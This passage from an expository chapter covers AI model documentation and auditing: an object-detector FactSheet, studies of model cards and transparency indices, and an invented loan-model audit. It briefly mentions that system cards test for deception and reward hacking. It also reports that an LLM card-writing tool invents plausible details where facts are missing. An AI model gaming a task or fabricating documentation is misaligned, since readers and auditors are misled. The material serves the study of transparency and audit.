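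This reply is convincing for readers inside a company. Carmen can ask Priya about anything missing, and step 6 gives her an occasion to. An outside buyer may never have that conversation, and the reply doesn't address suppliers who choose questions to suit themselves. For outside readers, a short list of fixed questions with tailored ones added would keep most of the benefits of both. Sacramento County's form works roughly this way, since every vendor gets the same questions, including one about rules specific to a place or industry.

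### The Object Detector FactSheet

Richards and colleagues also printed a complete FactSheet for the object detector in IBM's catalogue. The detector takes a photo, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each object it recognises, and attaches one of 80 labels, such as person, bicycle or car. It leaves out objects whose estimated probability is below a threshold, which is 0.7 unless the user sets another value between 0 and 1. The training data came from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

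The developer of the repair service can learn from these entries that the 80 labels include fire hydrants but not graffiti or broken glass. She would need to use another model, or train this one further, for those.

The FactSheet gives the detector's accuracy as 21 mAP, which stands for mean average precision. To calculate it, a tester compares each predicted box with the true one by their intersection over union,

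IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box).

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU reaches a chosen threshold.

Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A model that reports only its highest-confidence detections usually has high precision and low recall. Including less confident detections raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023), the main COCO measure averages this area over all object classes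 and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box in the example would pass at four of the ten thresholds.

A perfect score is 100. False alarms and badly placed boxes lower the score, as well as missed objects, so a score of 21 doesn't mean that the detector finds 21% of objects. The score also depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. In *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), one small model scores 48.6 by the ten-threshold measure and 65.8 when an IoU of 0.5 is enough. The FactSheet's text explains why mAP suits the task but doesn't state the thresholds. It probably uses the ten-threshold measure, since a detector of the same design scored 19.3 by that measure in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016). If so, 21 is now a very low score. *GTR* (2026) reports 59.4 for a detector that also runs in real time.

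The speed is 30 milliseconds for a 600-by-600-pixel image, including the processing before and after detection, on an Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card. The FactSheet rightly warns that times depend heavily on hardware, and that a model faster than another on a phone may be slower on a desktop card. The name of the card isn't enough to reproduce the figure. With the same type of card, *Speed/accuracy trade-offs* reports a limit of 25 images per second, or 40 milliseconds each, because one stage ran on the computer's main processor. A different processor or newer software could explain the gap. The small YOLO26 model takes 2.5 milliseconds, on a newer card and under different test conditions.

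### Noise, blur and attacks

More than half of the FactSheet is about robustness. The testers took 100 images from COCO's 2017 evaluation set and corrupted them with several kinds of noise, blur and other damage, each at five levels of severity. They then compared the detector's output on each corrupted image with its output on the original, using three measures:

- detection stability, the share of images for which the number of detected objects stays the same
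- set stability, the number of labels that appear in both outputs divided by the number that appear in at least one
- bounding box stability, the same ratio for the area inside the boxes.

In the FactSheet's example, the detector's labels are {person, teddy bear} before the corruption and {person, dog} after it. One label appears in both sets and three appear in at least one, so set stability is 1/3. The other two measures barely reflect the change. Box stability is 0.94 because the boxes hardly move, and the image counts as stable for detection because there are still two objects.

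All three stability measures compare the detector's outputs with each other, not with the correct answers, so a detector that reported one person filling every photo would be perfectly stable. Stability figures therefore need accuracy figures beside them, and the FactSheet has none for corrupted images.

Even at the lowest severity, random noise or blur cut stability to about 50%. The FactSheet calls the performance on noisy data "quite poor", which is frank for a document that accompanies a product. This warning is useful to the developer of the repair service, because residents may take photos in a hurry or in bad light.

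A figure near 0.5 from 100 images is not very precise. Detection stability is a simple share, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.05, or about ±0.10. The true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The test is good enough to show that the detector is fragile, but a rival that scored 0.56 on another 100 images might be no better. For a margin of m, the testers would need

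n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

images, where p is the expected share. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.03, that is about 1,070 images. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which sets out rules for comparing the speed of machine-learning systems, uses the same kind of formula to decide how many runs a timing needs, and for its strictest limits the answer is about 270,000.

The test of deliberate attacks is weaker. The testers used projected gradient descent, which estimates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Parts of the detector don't allow an exact calculation of the direction, so the testers estimated it from the detector's outputs for 15 noisy copies of each image. For lack of time, they took only one step instead of repeating the process. The largest change they allowed to any colour value ranged from 10 to 50, on a scale from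 0 to 255.

This test used two measures of stability. On the first, an image counted as stable if the attack didn't reduce the number of detected objects. On the second, it counted as stable if the attack didn't remove any of the original labels. Imaginary objects added by the attack didn't count against the detector. The FactSheet concludes that the detector is "not very robust" and would probably do worse against an attacker who takes more steps or can see inside the model. The results don't show whether the attack did more harm than random noise of the same size, because the testers scored the two tests differently. Still, the FactSheet gives the method, the size of the changes and the number of images, which is far more than the fictional fingerprint supplier disclosed in the 2019 sample.

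### Gaps that the FactSheet admits

The entry on domain shift, another name for dataset shift, is one sentence saying that it was not evaluated. No one certified the detector's robustness, which would have meant proving mathematically that small changes to an image can't alter the output. The testers did not try attacks that force a particular wrong label, hide one class of object or create fake objects. The FactSheet also calls the detector "essentially a black box" that cannot explain its predictions.

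On bias, the FactSheet cites a study of gender bias in programs that caption COCO images, and says that nobody has fully evaluated other kinds of bias. The study did not test this detector. The detector has one label for people, "person", so it can't get anyone's gender wrong, but it might miss some people more often than others, and the FactSheet has no figures on that.

Most of the poor conditions listed are common sense, such as bad lighting, low resolution and partly cut-off objects. The list also includes a warning that a model trained to detect cars may mistake a truck for a car or miss it, although "truck" is one of this detector's 80 labels. For the repair service, the missing test of domain shift matters most. The developer can learn that the detector is sensitive to noise, but she would have to test it herself on residents' photos of damaged property.

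### What a reader would need to repeat the tests

Auditors call their own repetition of a supplier's test reperformance. An auditor who wanted to repeat these tests could follow the FactSheet's links to the model and the dataset, but she would also need

- the exact model file and its version
- the list of images in each test, and of the images used in training
- the IoU thresholds behind the 21 mAP
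- the probability threshold in the stability tests, since it affects how many objects the detector reports
- the software versions, and the random seeds that generated the noise
- the robustness results as numbers, because the FactSheet presents them mainly as graphs.

The FactSheet describes the accuracy test data only as "a subset" of COCO's validation images. It describes the 100 robustness images as randomly selected and "class-distinct", which is puzzling for a detector with 80 classes. If the testers picked images to cover many classes, the sample wasn't a simple random one, and the margin of ±0.10 is only approximate.

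The auditor needs the list of training images to check for overlap with the test images. The detectors in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs* were trained on all of COCO's training images and some of its validation images, with 8,000 held back for testing. *SSD-MobilenetV1*, the record of another detector of this design, also lists validation images among the training data. If IBM's detector was trained in a similar way, some of the 100 test images may have been in its training set, and the stability figures could be too favourable.

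Detectors of this design also come in several versions with different scores. OpenVINO's *ssd_mobilenet_v1_coco* has an accuracy of 23.3%. In *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, one version's accuracy fell from 23.1% to 22.3% when developers converted it for phone software, which removes duplicate boxes differently. An auditor who downloaded a version and measured 23% accuracy couldn't tell whether IBM had understated the accuracy or she had tested a different model.

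A few more lines in the FactSheet would have prevented much of this confusion. *mobilenet-v1-ssd300.onnx model* (2019), a very short record of a converted detector of the same design, names the test image set and the dated archive that the model came from. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the file, so an auditor can check that she has the same file. The record gives the model's quality as "0.21%", presumably a slip for 0.21, or 21%. Because the record identifies the file and the images, an auditor could run the test again and correct the figure.

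## 2019–2026: what developers write down and what they leave out

Even the FactSheet for IBM's object detector, which Richards and colleagues printed in full, lacks details that an auditor would need. Most records come from developers who are less interested in documentation than Richards and colleagues and have plenty of other work. Since 2019, researchers have watched such developers fill in forms, interviewed people who read the forms, and tallied the contents of tens of thousands of published records.

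### Forgotten steps and "not applicable"

*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first such studies. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about how they documented models and what they might use a FactSheet for. They also gave nine IBM developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, based on the original proposal. The developers then wrote FactSheets for their own models, as if for a marketplace where strangers would compare them. Later, six of the nine tried again with only ten questions, in one-hour sessions with a researcher.

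The developers liked the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming, so length was not the main problem. Some had forgotten how they transformed their training data, or which settings they had tried before the final model. One dataset had only 1,000 rows, and the transformations reduced its 25 columns to 12. Reconstructing those transformations took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist who did the work was still available. The code eventually turned up in an old notebook file. If the data scientist had left or the file had been missing, it might have been impossible to work out what was done.

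Most developers assumed that bias would not affect their model, even when further questions from the researchers showed that it could. They answered that questions about bias were not applicable, much as the imaginary company DataTrendly answered "N/A" to a question that clearly applied to it. Hind and colleagues add that developers who know about bias metrics may be content to report that the data contain no protected attributes, such as race. That doesn't rule out bias, because a postcode can reveal much the same information.

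Developers also struggled to say when their models should not be used, and they often didn't know what readers would want. Hind and colleagues found two exceptions. One team, which had models for staff retention and pay, knew who its reviewers were. In financial services, separate teams write roughly 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they know.

This is a small study of one company's staff, and the paper rarely gives the number of developers who had each problem. The developers were also writing for an imaginary marketplace and might have tried harder for a real one. But the imaginary setting is unlikely to explain why they forgot steps, because having a real customer or regulator wouldn't help them remember.

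### A healthcare team and its readers

A real project came next. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare AI organisation that adopted IBM's method of designing templates for particular readers. Over three months its staff worked on FactSheets for four models:

- a set of models, treated as one, that finds relevant insurance rules for people investigating fraud in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes
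- a model that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay
- a model that identifies likely complications of surgery
- a model that identifies groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did.

The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with the FactSheets' creators and ten with readers. The team had finished only the FactSheets for the fraud and mortality models, so the readers commented on only those two.

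The ten readers gave the FactSheets high marks on all seven qualities they rated, including completeness, supporting evidence and vocabulary. Nine preferred the FactSheets to their earlier documentation, but seven named something missing when the researchers asked. The reader with a regulatory role had the longest list, which included the fraud model's known risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The template fields the paper lists for this model include one for what sets the product apart in the market, but none for known risks. The closest fields cover bias, conditions in which the model does poorly, and when to stop using it.

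Two other readers wanted to know what counts as a good or bad score. A researcher wanted the data sources and the details of data cleaning, which IBM's developers had tended to forget. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that the interview questions may have made readers notice gaps. If so, a reader's satisfaction is a poor test of completeness, because people can be happy with a document that omits something they haven't thought about.

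Each team member reported spending between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet. Their hours total 39 for the fraud model and 33 for the mortality model, excluding the readers' time. Members spent some of those hours searching old documents for facts. One member tried to save time by starting before he had talked to any readers, and had to rewrite much of the draft.

The study's three authors had all helped design the method, and they also analysed the interviews. The study had no comparison group and did not check the FactSheets' statements against the models. People may be polite about a method when talking to its inventors, so the complaints deserve more weight than the praise.

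### What 32,111 model cards contain

Most developers write documentation without a researcher's help, and many publish their models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that provides guidelines for model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined every model on the site as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 repositories (folders that hold a model's files), 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

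Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7.5% of all repositories, including those without cards, had a section on limitations. A developer can describe training by reporting what she did, but an evaluation requires another test, and a section on limitations requires her to look for ways her own work fails.

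Even a section with the right heading may contain little. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in each section by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards. The true share is probably higher, since sorting sentences can miss scores in a table. Those results were mostly averages over a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to get results broken down by group. Among the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers. A disclaimer such as "not intended for production" may protect the developer, but it doesn't help the user predict when the model will fail.

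Only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had written 542 of these automatically. A person had apparently written the section in the other 97, or 0.3% of the cards.

Later counts vary widely. For *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias, often superficially. These figures are far higher than those from 2022, but the sample is small and the researchers counted passing mentions, so they don't show that developers improved. García-Barceló, Tomás and Mazón found an ethics section in only 16.8% of a more recent sample of 61,665 cards (cited in *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026).

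Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information alone. This variety makes cards hard to compare. A keyword search can also miss a section with an unusual name, so the rates from 2022 may be somewhat too low.

Better templates would not necessarily stop developers from leaving things out. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements for model documentation, mainly from 26 published guidelines, and checked which ones templates and real cards covered. IBM's FactSheet template covered 24 and the original model card template 20. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 between them, and five cards for models trending in early 2025 covered 11 between them, so any single card may have covered fewer. Only one of the ten cards reported an audit, and none mentioned a certificate.

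The FactSheet template did better than the model card partly because it includes questions about keeping a model accurate over time and about redress for people it harms. But this comparison was between blank forms. When the developers in IBM's own study were asked about bias, they answered that it didn't apply.

### Do better cards attract more users?

Arnold and colleagues had hoped that customers would reward suppliers for disclosure. Popular models have fuller records. In Liang and colleagues' sample, the cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a study of 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, reports that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. *Learning From the Best*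 (2026) cites a similar result for the quality of model cards.

Good cards may attract users, but popular models may also come from organisations with the staff to write good cards. To separate the two explanations, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment. They picked 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee, also an author of the paper, wrote detailed cards for them. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The effect of a card is the difference

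(change in downloads with a new card) − (change in downloads without one),

which removes any rise or fall that affected all the models.

The researchers added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the control models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%). Downloads of the controls for that batch rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was close to zero, at −0.2 percentage points.

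Liang and colleagues uploaded the two batches in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022, so the three weeks after each upload included Thanksgiving on 24 November. The holiday also fell within the comparison period for the control models. The researchers' suggestion that it may have hidden an effect in the first batch is therefore unconvincing.

Pooling the batches doesn't give a clear answer either. The average rise is about 12% when weighted by the number of models, but about 3% when weighted by the precision of each estimate, which is close to the 2.4% rise among the first batch's controls. A good card may therefore increase downloads noticeably or hardly at all. Even a firm result would show only that cards attract users, and a supplier could also attract users with a well-written card that was inaccurate.

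The new cards took 40 minutes each on average and ran to about 600 words, whereas the healthcare team spent 33 to 39 hours on each finished FactSheet. An outsider can quickly organize public information but can't report tests that nobody ran or decisions that nobody recorded.

### System cards and the largest developers

Companies that build the most capable models publish system cards, long reports on the capabilities, risks and safeguards of a major model or system. Mamirov and colleagues compared the model and system cards of five developers for models released in 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations and tests for biological risks, cybersecurity risks and deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 described the system as a whole in the most detail, and included studies of the model's inner workings and of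 reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure). Google's card for Gemini 3 covered training data and architecture as well as safety, Meta's card for Llama 4 had more on environmental impact, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and misuse.

Each developer chose what to put in its cards, so a reader comparing deception tests, for example, may find them in one card and not in another. The cards cover far more than the original model card did, but a long report can still leave out basic facts.

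The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, large models that can serve as the basis for many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a fact that the company should disclose. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

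Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people used the models, and what effects the models had. They reported many tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. The same gap weakens the object detector's FactSheet.

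Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI could therefore publish extensive safety tests without disclosing what kind of model it had tested. It may have good commercial reasons for this, but outside researchers have less information to help them explain a test result.

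The average had been 58 in 2024. Part of the drop came from changes in the scoring and in the set of companies. The researchers changed the indicators, making several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average is about 49. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

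In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, perhaps because they are more open or perhaps just because they know where to find the answers.

IBM, which invented FactSheets, came first, but that doesn't prove that FactSheets work. IBM and the companies in second and third place all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may insist on facts that consumers don't ask for, which would fit Arnold and colleagues' theory of customer pressure better than any result from the download experiment does.

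Scores also depend on what the scorer values. Mamirov and colleagues rated the public documentation of 50 models and gave xAI about 80%, while the Index gave it 14 out of 100. The main reason for the gap is probably that Mamirov and colleagues assigned 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, whereas the Index has many indicators for data and computing power. The two studies may also have looked at different models, since the Index scored xAI for Grok 3.

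Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and took the majority verdict. Grading all 50 models cost less than $3. The 50 models lost the most points for tests of deception (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact (124), and child safety (116). Some of these gaps may be harmless, because the sample includes vision models, for which a deception test may make little sense. The paper reports no comparison with human graders, so small differences between companies mean little.

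### Facts in other documents

A fact missing from a model card may be in a paper that the card links to. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters, using documents they collected in August 2026. They studied 26 models that write code, from ten publishers, and looked for evidence on 20 subjects, such as licensing, privacy, energy use and the pay of data labellers. They read the model cards first, then followed the cards' links to technical papers, dataset cards, code repositories and pages about the publisher, for a total of 77 documents.

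A language model scored each document on each subject by answering five questions in order. Does the document mention the subject? Does it go beyond a bare assertion? Is it specific? Could an outsider identify what it refers to? Does it offer something an outsider can check, such as a link or a figure? The score is the number of yes answers before the first no. The model had to quote a passage for every yes, and software confirmed that each passage was in the document. Two researchers also scored a sample by hand. On 80 items that both scored, they agreed exactly with each other 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 69% of the time.

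The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents, and the share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. For instance, none of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, but several of the papers gave figures. The linked documents added much less information about labour. Even with every document included, 58% to 85% of the models had no evidence on fair pay, working conditions or legal employment.

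Disclosure can appear to worsen or improve depending on whether reviewers include the documents that cards link to. Xu and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models using the cards alone and found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and documentation, for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models. Required fields such as the model's identity were always filled in, while fields for limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often empty. But Xu and colleagues found that the same tool reported energy use as missing for the model OLMo 2, even though it had identified the technical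 paper, which gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. An empty field therefore shows only that the tool didn't find the information, which developers may still have published.

A buyer who reads only the card learns nothing about OLMo 2's energy use, so it may not matter much to them whether the developer disclosed it elsewhere. It matters a great deal to an auditor, because "the developer did not disclose this" is a more serious finding than "this was not on the card".

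### Why a filled-in field may not be true

A completeness score measures the share of fields that a developer has filled in. Multiplying it by the share of those entries that are true gives the share of fields with a true answer. A record with 60% of its fields filled in, all correctly, has true answers for 60% of its fields. A record with 95% filled in, of which only 60% are true, scores higher for completeness but has true answers for only 57% of its fields, and another 38% mislead the reader.

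An entry can be false without anyone lying, for example when it describes a different model. StarCoder2 comes in three sizes, and its paper reports carbon emissions for the two smaller ones, with the largest to be added later. The largest model's card links to this paper, so Xu and colleagues' method gave that model full marks for emissions. The cards of two Qwen models link to code repositories that now describe a later generation. Code Llama's card gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while its paper gives 228.55 tonnes for 12. Both figures may be right, but a reader who sees only one could easily attach it to the wrong set of models. Such errors hardly changed the study's averages, but they would matter to anyone choosing one of these models.

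Many developers also name a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, in the licence field but leave out its text. These licences let others reuse a model if they pass on the licence text and any copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of 4,077 models with such labels did not include the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications in the same study. The developers probably meant to allow reuse, but a company that relies on the label can't easily meet the licence's conditions and may be using the model without legal permission.

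Licence labels can also change between a dataset and the applications that depend on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Each licence type that imposes further obligations survived to the application in fewer than 7% of cases, while permissive licences survived in 95.1%. An application's licence field can therefore look correct even when the original dataset had stricter terms.

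Language models create a new problem because they make it easy to fill every field, even when the information is missing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports a test of a tool that writes model cards from the files in a repository. It found no factual errors in 54% of the cards, and the others typically had one section with a mistake. That is respectable for a first draft, but where the files lacked a detail, the tool tended to supply a plausible one. An invented answer looks like any other, so readers can't see that information is missing, as they could with a blank field.

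*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting tests of language models, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that their tests were rigorous, when it shows only that they reported them fully. A developer could describe a badly designed safety test in complete detail and still get the highest score.

In 2019, Hind and colleagues asked whether it was enough for companies to report their own facts, or whether outside bodies should check them. Reading more documents can't fully settle this question, because the same company usually wrote most of them. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a measure of disclosure only. They point out that checking whether a company paid its data workers fairly would require evidence beyond the public documents, such as the company's internal records.

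## 2020–2026: how auditors work from the records

An auditor may have access to much more than the public documents, such as internal test files, the service's logs and the staff who built the model. If the company allows it, she can also run the model herself.

### Five stages and their documents

Journalists and outside researchers tend to audit a system after it is in use. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies also have their own teams audit systems before launch. Most of these researchers worked at Google, and they included those who had led the model card and datasheet proposals. Outside auditors could often test only a model's outputs, while internal auditors could also see the training data and earlier versions of the model, and could recommend cancelling a product before it harmed anyone.

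The team would audit against the company's own published principles, such as fairness and privacy, because there is no agreed standard. The audit has five stages.

| Stage | The auditors' task | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and which principles apply | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
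| Mapping | Find out who built what, and how the system could fail | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, interview notes, a first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | A checklist of expected documents; model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; a chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
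| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | An updated risk analysis, a plan for repairs, a design history file, a summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team works out how a design could go wrong and what would happen if it did. Testing then concentrates on the most serious risks. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where makers must record how they designed and checked each product. An auditor could use such a file to reconstruct important decisions long after the developers had moved on.

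Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two imaginary projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when customers smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. The datasheet for the booth's training photos shows a fairly even gender split, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger, so a tester who reads it knows to try the booth on older customers. After the audit, the company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and cancel the child abuse tool. Because both projects are imaginary, they show how the documents fit together but not whether the method catches faults in practice.

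When documents are missing, auditors can have the product team write them afterwards or can write the documents themselves. The audit can then continue, but the new documents are weak evidence. The IBM developers whom Hind and colleagues studied had forgotten how they transformed their data, and an auditor who writes a model card herself can't treat it as the team's account. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation.

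### Why an auditor's own test counts for more

Auditors of company accounts have explicit rules for weighing evidence. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can edit a test result.

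Suppose an engineer tests a model, a colleague copies the score onto a slide, and a manager copies it from there into a FactSheet. An auditor who reads the FactSheet relies on all three to be careful and honest, and all three work for a company that wants a high score. If she opens the original output file, she relies only on the engineer. If she runs the test herself, she doesn't have to rely on any of them to report the score, but she still depends on the company to provide the right model and test data.

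Under the standard, more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so ten presentations that repeat the same accuracy figure are no better than one. Interviews with staff are not enough by themselves to show that a control works. An auditor who uses the company's data has to test whether the data are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them so. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to do enough further work to resolve the conflict.

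These rules for financial audits fit models imperfectly. A bank balance has one correct value, but a model's accuracy depends on the test cases. Direct evidence can also be irrelevant, for instance if the auditor tests the wrong version of the model.

### An invented loan model: checking the record

The bank, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and its FactSheet makes four claims:

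- the bank trained the model on 40,000 records of past loans
- the model correctly predicted repayment or default for 91.2% of 5,000 other loans
- in testing, the model approved 51% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B
- an independent validator approved version 3.2, the current version, in January.

The auditor starts by agreeing on criteria with the bank. Each claim must have evidence, the live service must perform as well as the FactSheet reports, and the bank must be able to justify any large gap in approval rates. They agree on the criteria first because a bank that already knew the results could argue for criteria that its model meets.

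Auditors often have to write much of the standard themselves. For New York City's law on automated hiring tools, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes its criteria partly from the law and partly from experience with earlier assessments. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different findings about the same tool. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites similar criticism of early audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose reports were said to be weak where the criteria and the relevance of the evidence were unclear. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* reports that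 the lack of a clear standard makes some auditors hesitant to take on AI work.

The auditor next requests the model file and code for every version the bank used in the past year, the training and test data, the original test output, the validator's report, and the service's logs. She compares what arrives with a checklist and notes what is missing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for testing how well AI developers understand their own research, recommends that auditors weigh the absence of expected documents as evidence. This rule is sensible for any audit, because otherwise a company could improve its result by keeping fewer records.

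She then traces each claim to its source. The validator's signed report supports the claim about version 3.2. To check the training data, she picks 60 of the 40,000 records at random, compares each with the original loan file, and finds that all 60 match.

If a fraction p of the records contained errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If 5% of the records are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Nearly 2,000 records could still be wrong. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need to check about 300 records and find no errors.

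The calculation assumes that every record had the same chance of selection, independently of the others. The draws are not strictly independent if she never picks the same record twice, but with 40,000 records this makes almost no difference. The calculation also assumes that she sampled from the complete set used to train the model and would recognise any error she saw. If she had picked 60 records because they looked suspicious, the result would apply only to those 60. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors may not project results from hand-picked items to the rest.

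Even a proper random sample can miss a local problem. If one branch supplied 1% of the records and got every one wrong, the sample would have a 55% chance of including none of them. A sample of training records also can't reveal loans that someone left out of the data. To find those, the auditor has to pick loans from the bank's ledger and look for them in the training set.

She has the same problem with the FactSheet. By tracing its claims to evidence, she can find a claim without support, but not an event that nobody entered. Financial auditors similarly distinguish tests for overstatement from tests for understatement. To find missing entries, she also works backwards from the service's logs, which show that the bank switched to version 3.3 on 9 February. This version appears in neither the FactSheet nor the validator's report. She could not have found it without good logs, and *Can AI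 be Auditable?* (2025) lists poor documentation and logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

The engineer responsible tells her in an interview that the update only made the service faster. His answer isn't enough by itself, so she compares the two versions. The model file has the same hash in both, so the model is unchanged, but the update replaced the code that prepares applications for the model.

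### Repeating the accuracy test

The auditor now runs the live version on the same 5,000 test loans. It gets 4,480 correct, or 89.6%. The FactSheet's figure of 91.2% would mean 4,560 correct.

If she had used a fresh sample of 5,000 loans, a difference of one percentage point could easily have been due to chance. But the same model and code should give the same answers on the same loans, apart from rare rounding differences, so even a small gap needs an explanation.

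She can't tell the cause from the averages, so she compares the two runs loan by loan. They disagree on 130 loans. The January run was right about 105 of them and the new run about 25, a net loss of 80. All 130 applicants had left their income blank. The old code replaced a blank with the average income, but the new code replaces it with zero, which makes the applicant look unable to repay.

With the old code, she gets 91.2% again. The FactSheet's figure was correct for version 3.2, but it is wrong for the service customers now use. An auditor who only checked the FactSheet against January's output file would have missed the error.

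The mistake could instead be in the auditor's own code, so a rerun isn't automatically right. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for such mistakes in their own audit of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. They identified five kinds of technical failure that could produce a conclusion without leaving any sign in the reported numbers. None of their results counted as confirmed after six checks. This single case study covered two models and five benchmarks, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is a good reason to publish an audit's code along with its conclusions.

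### Approval rates and the 80% rule

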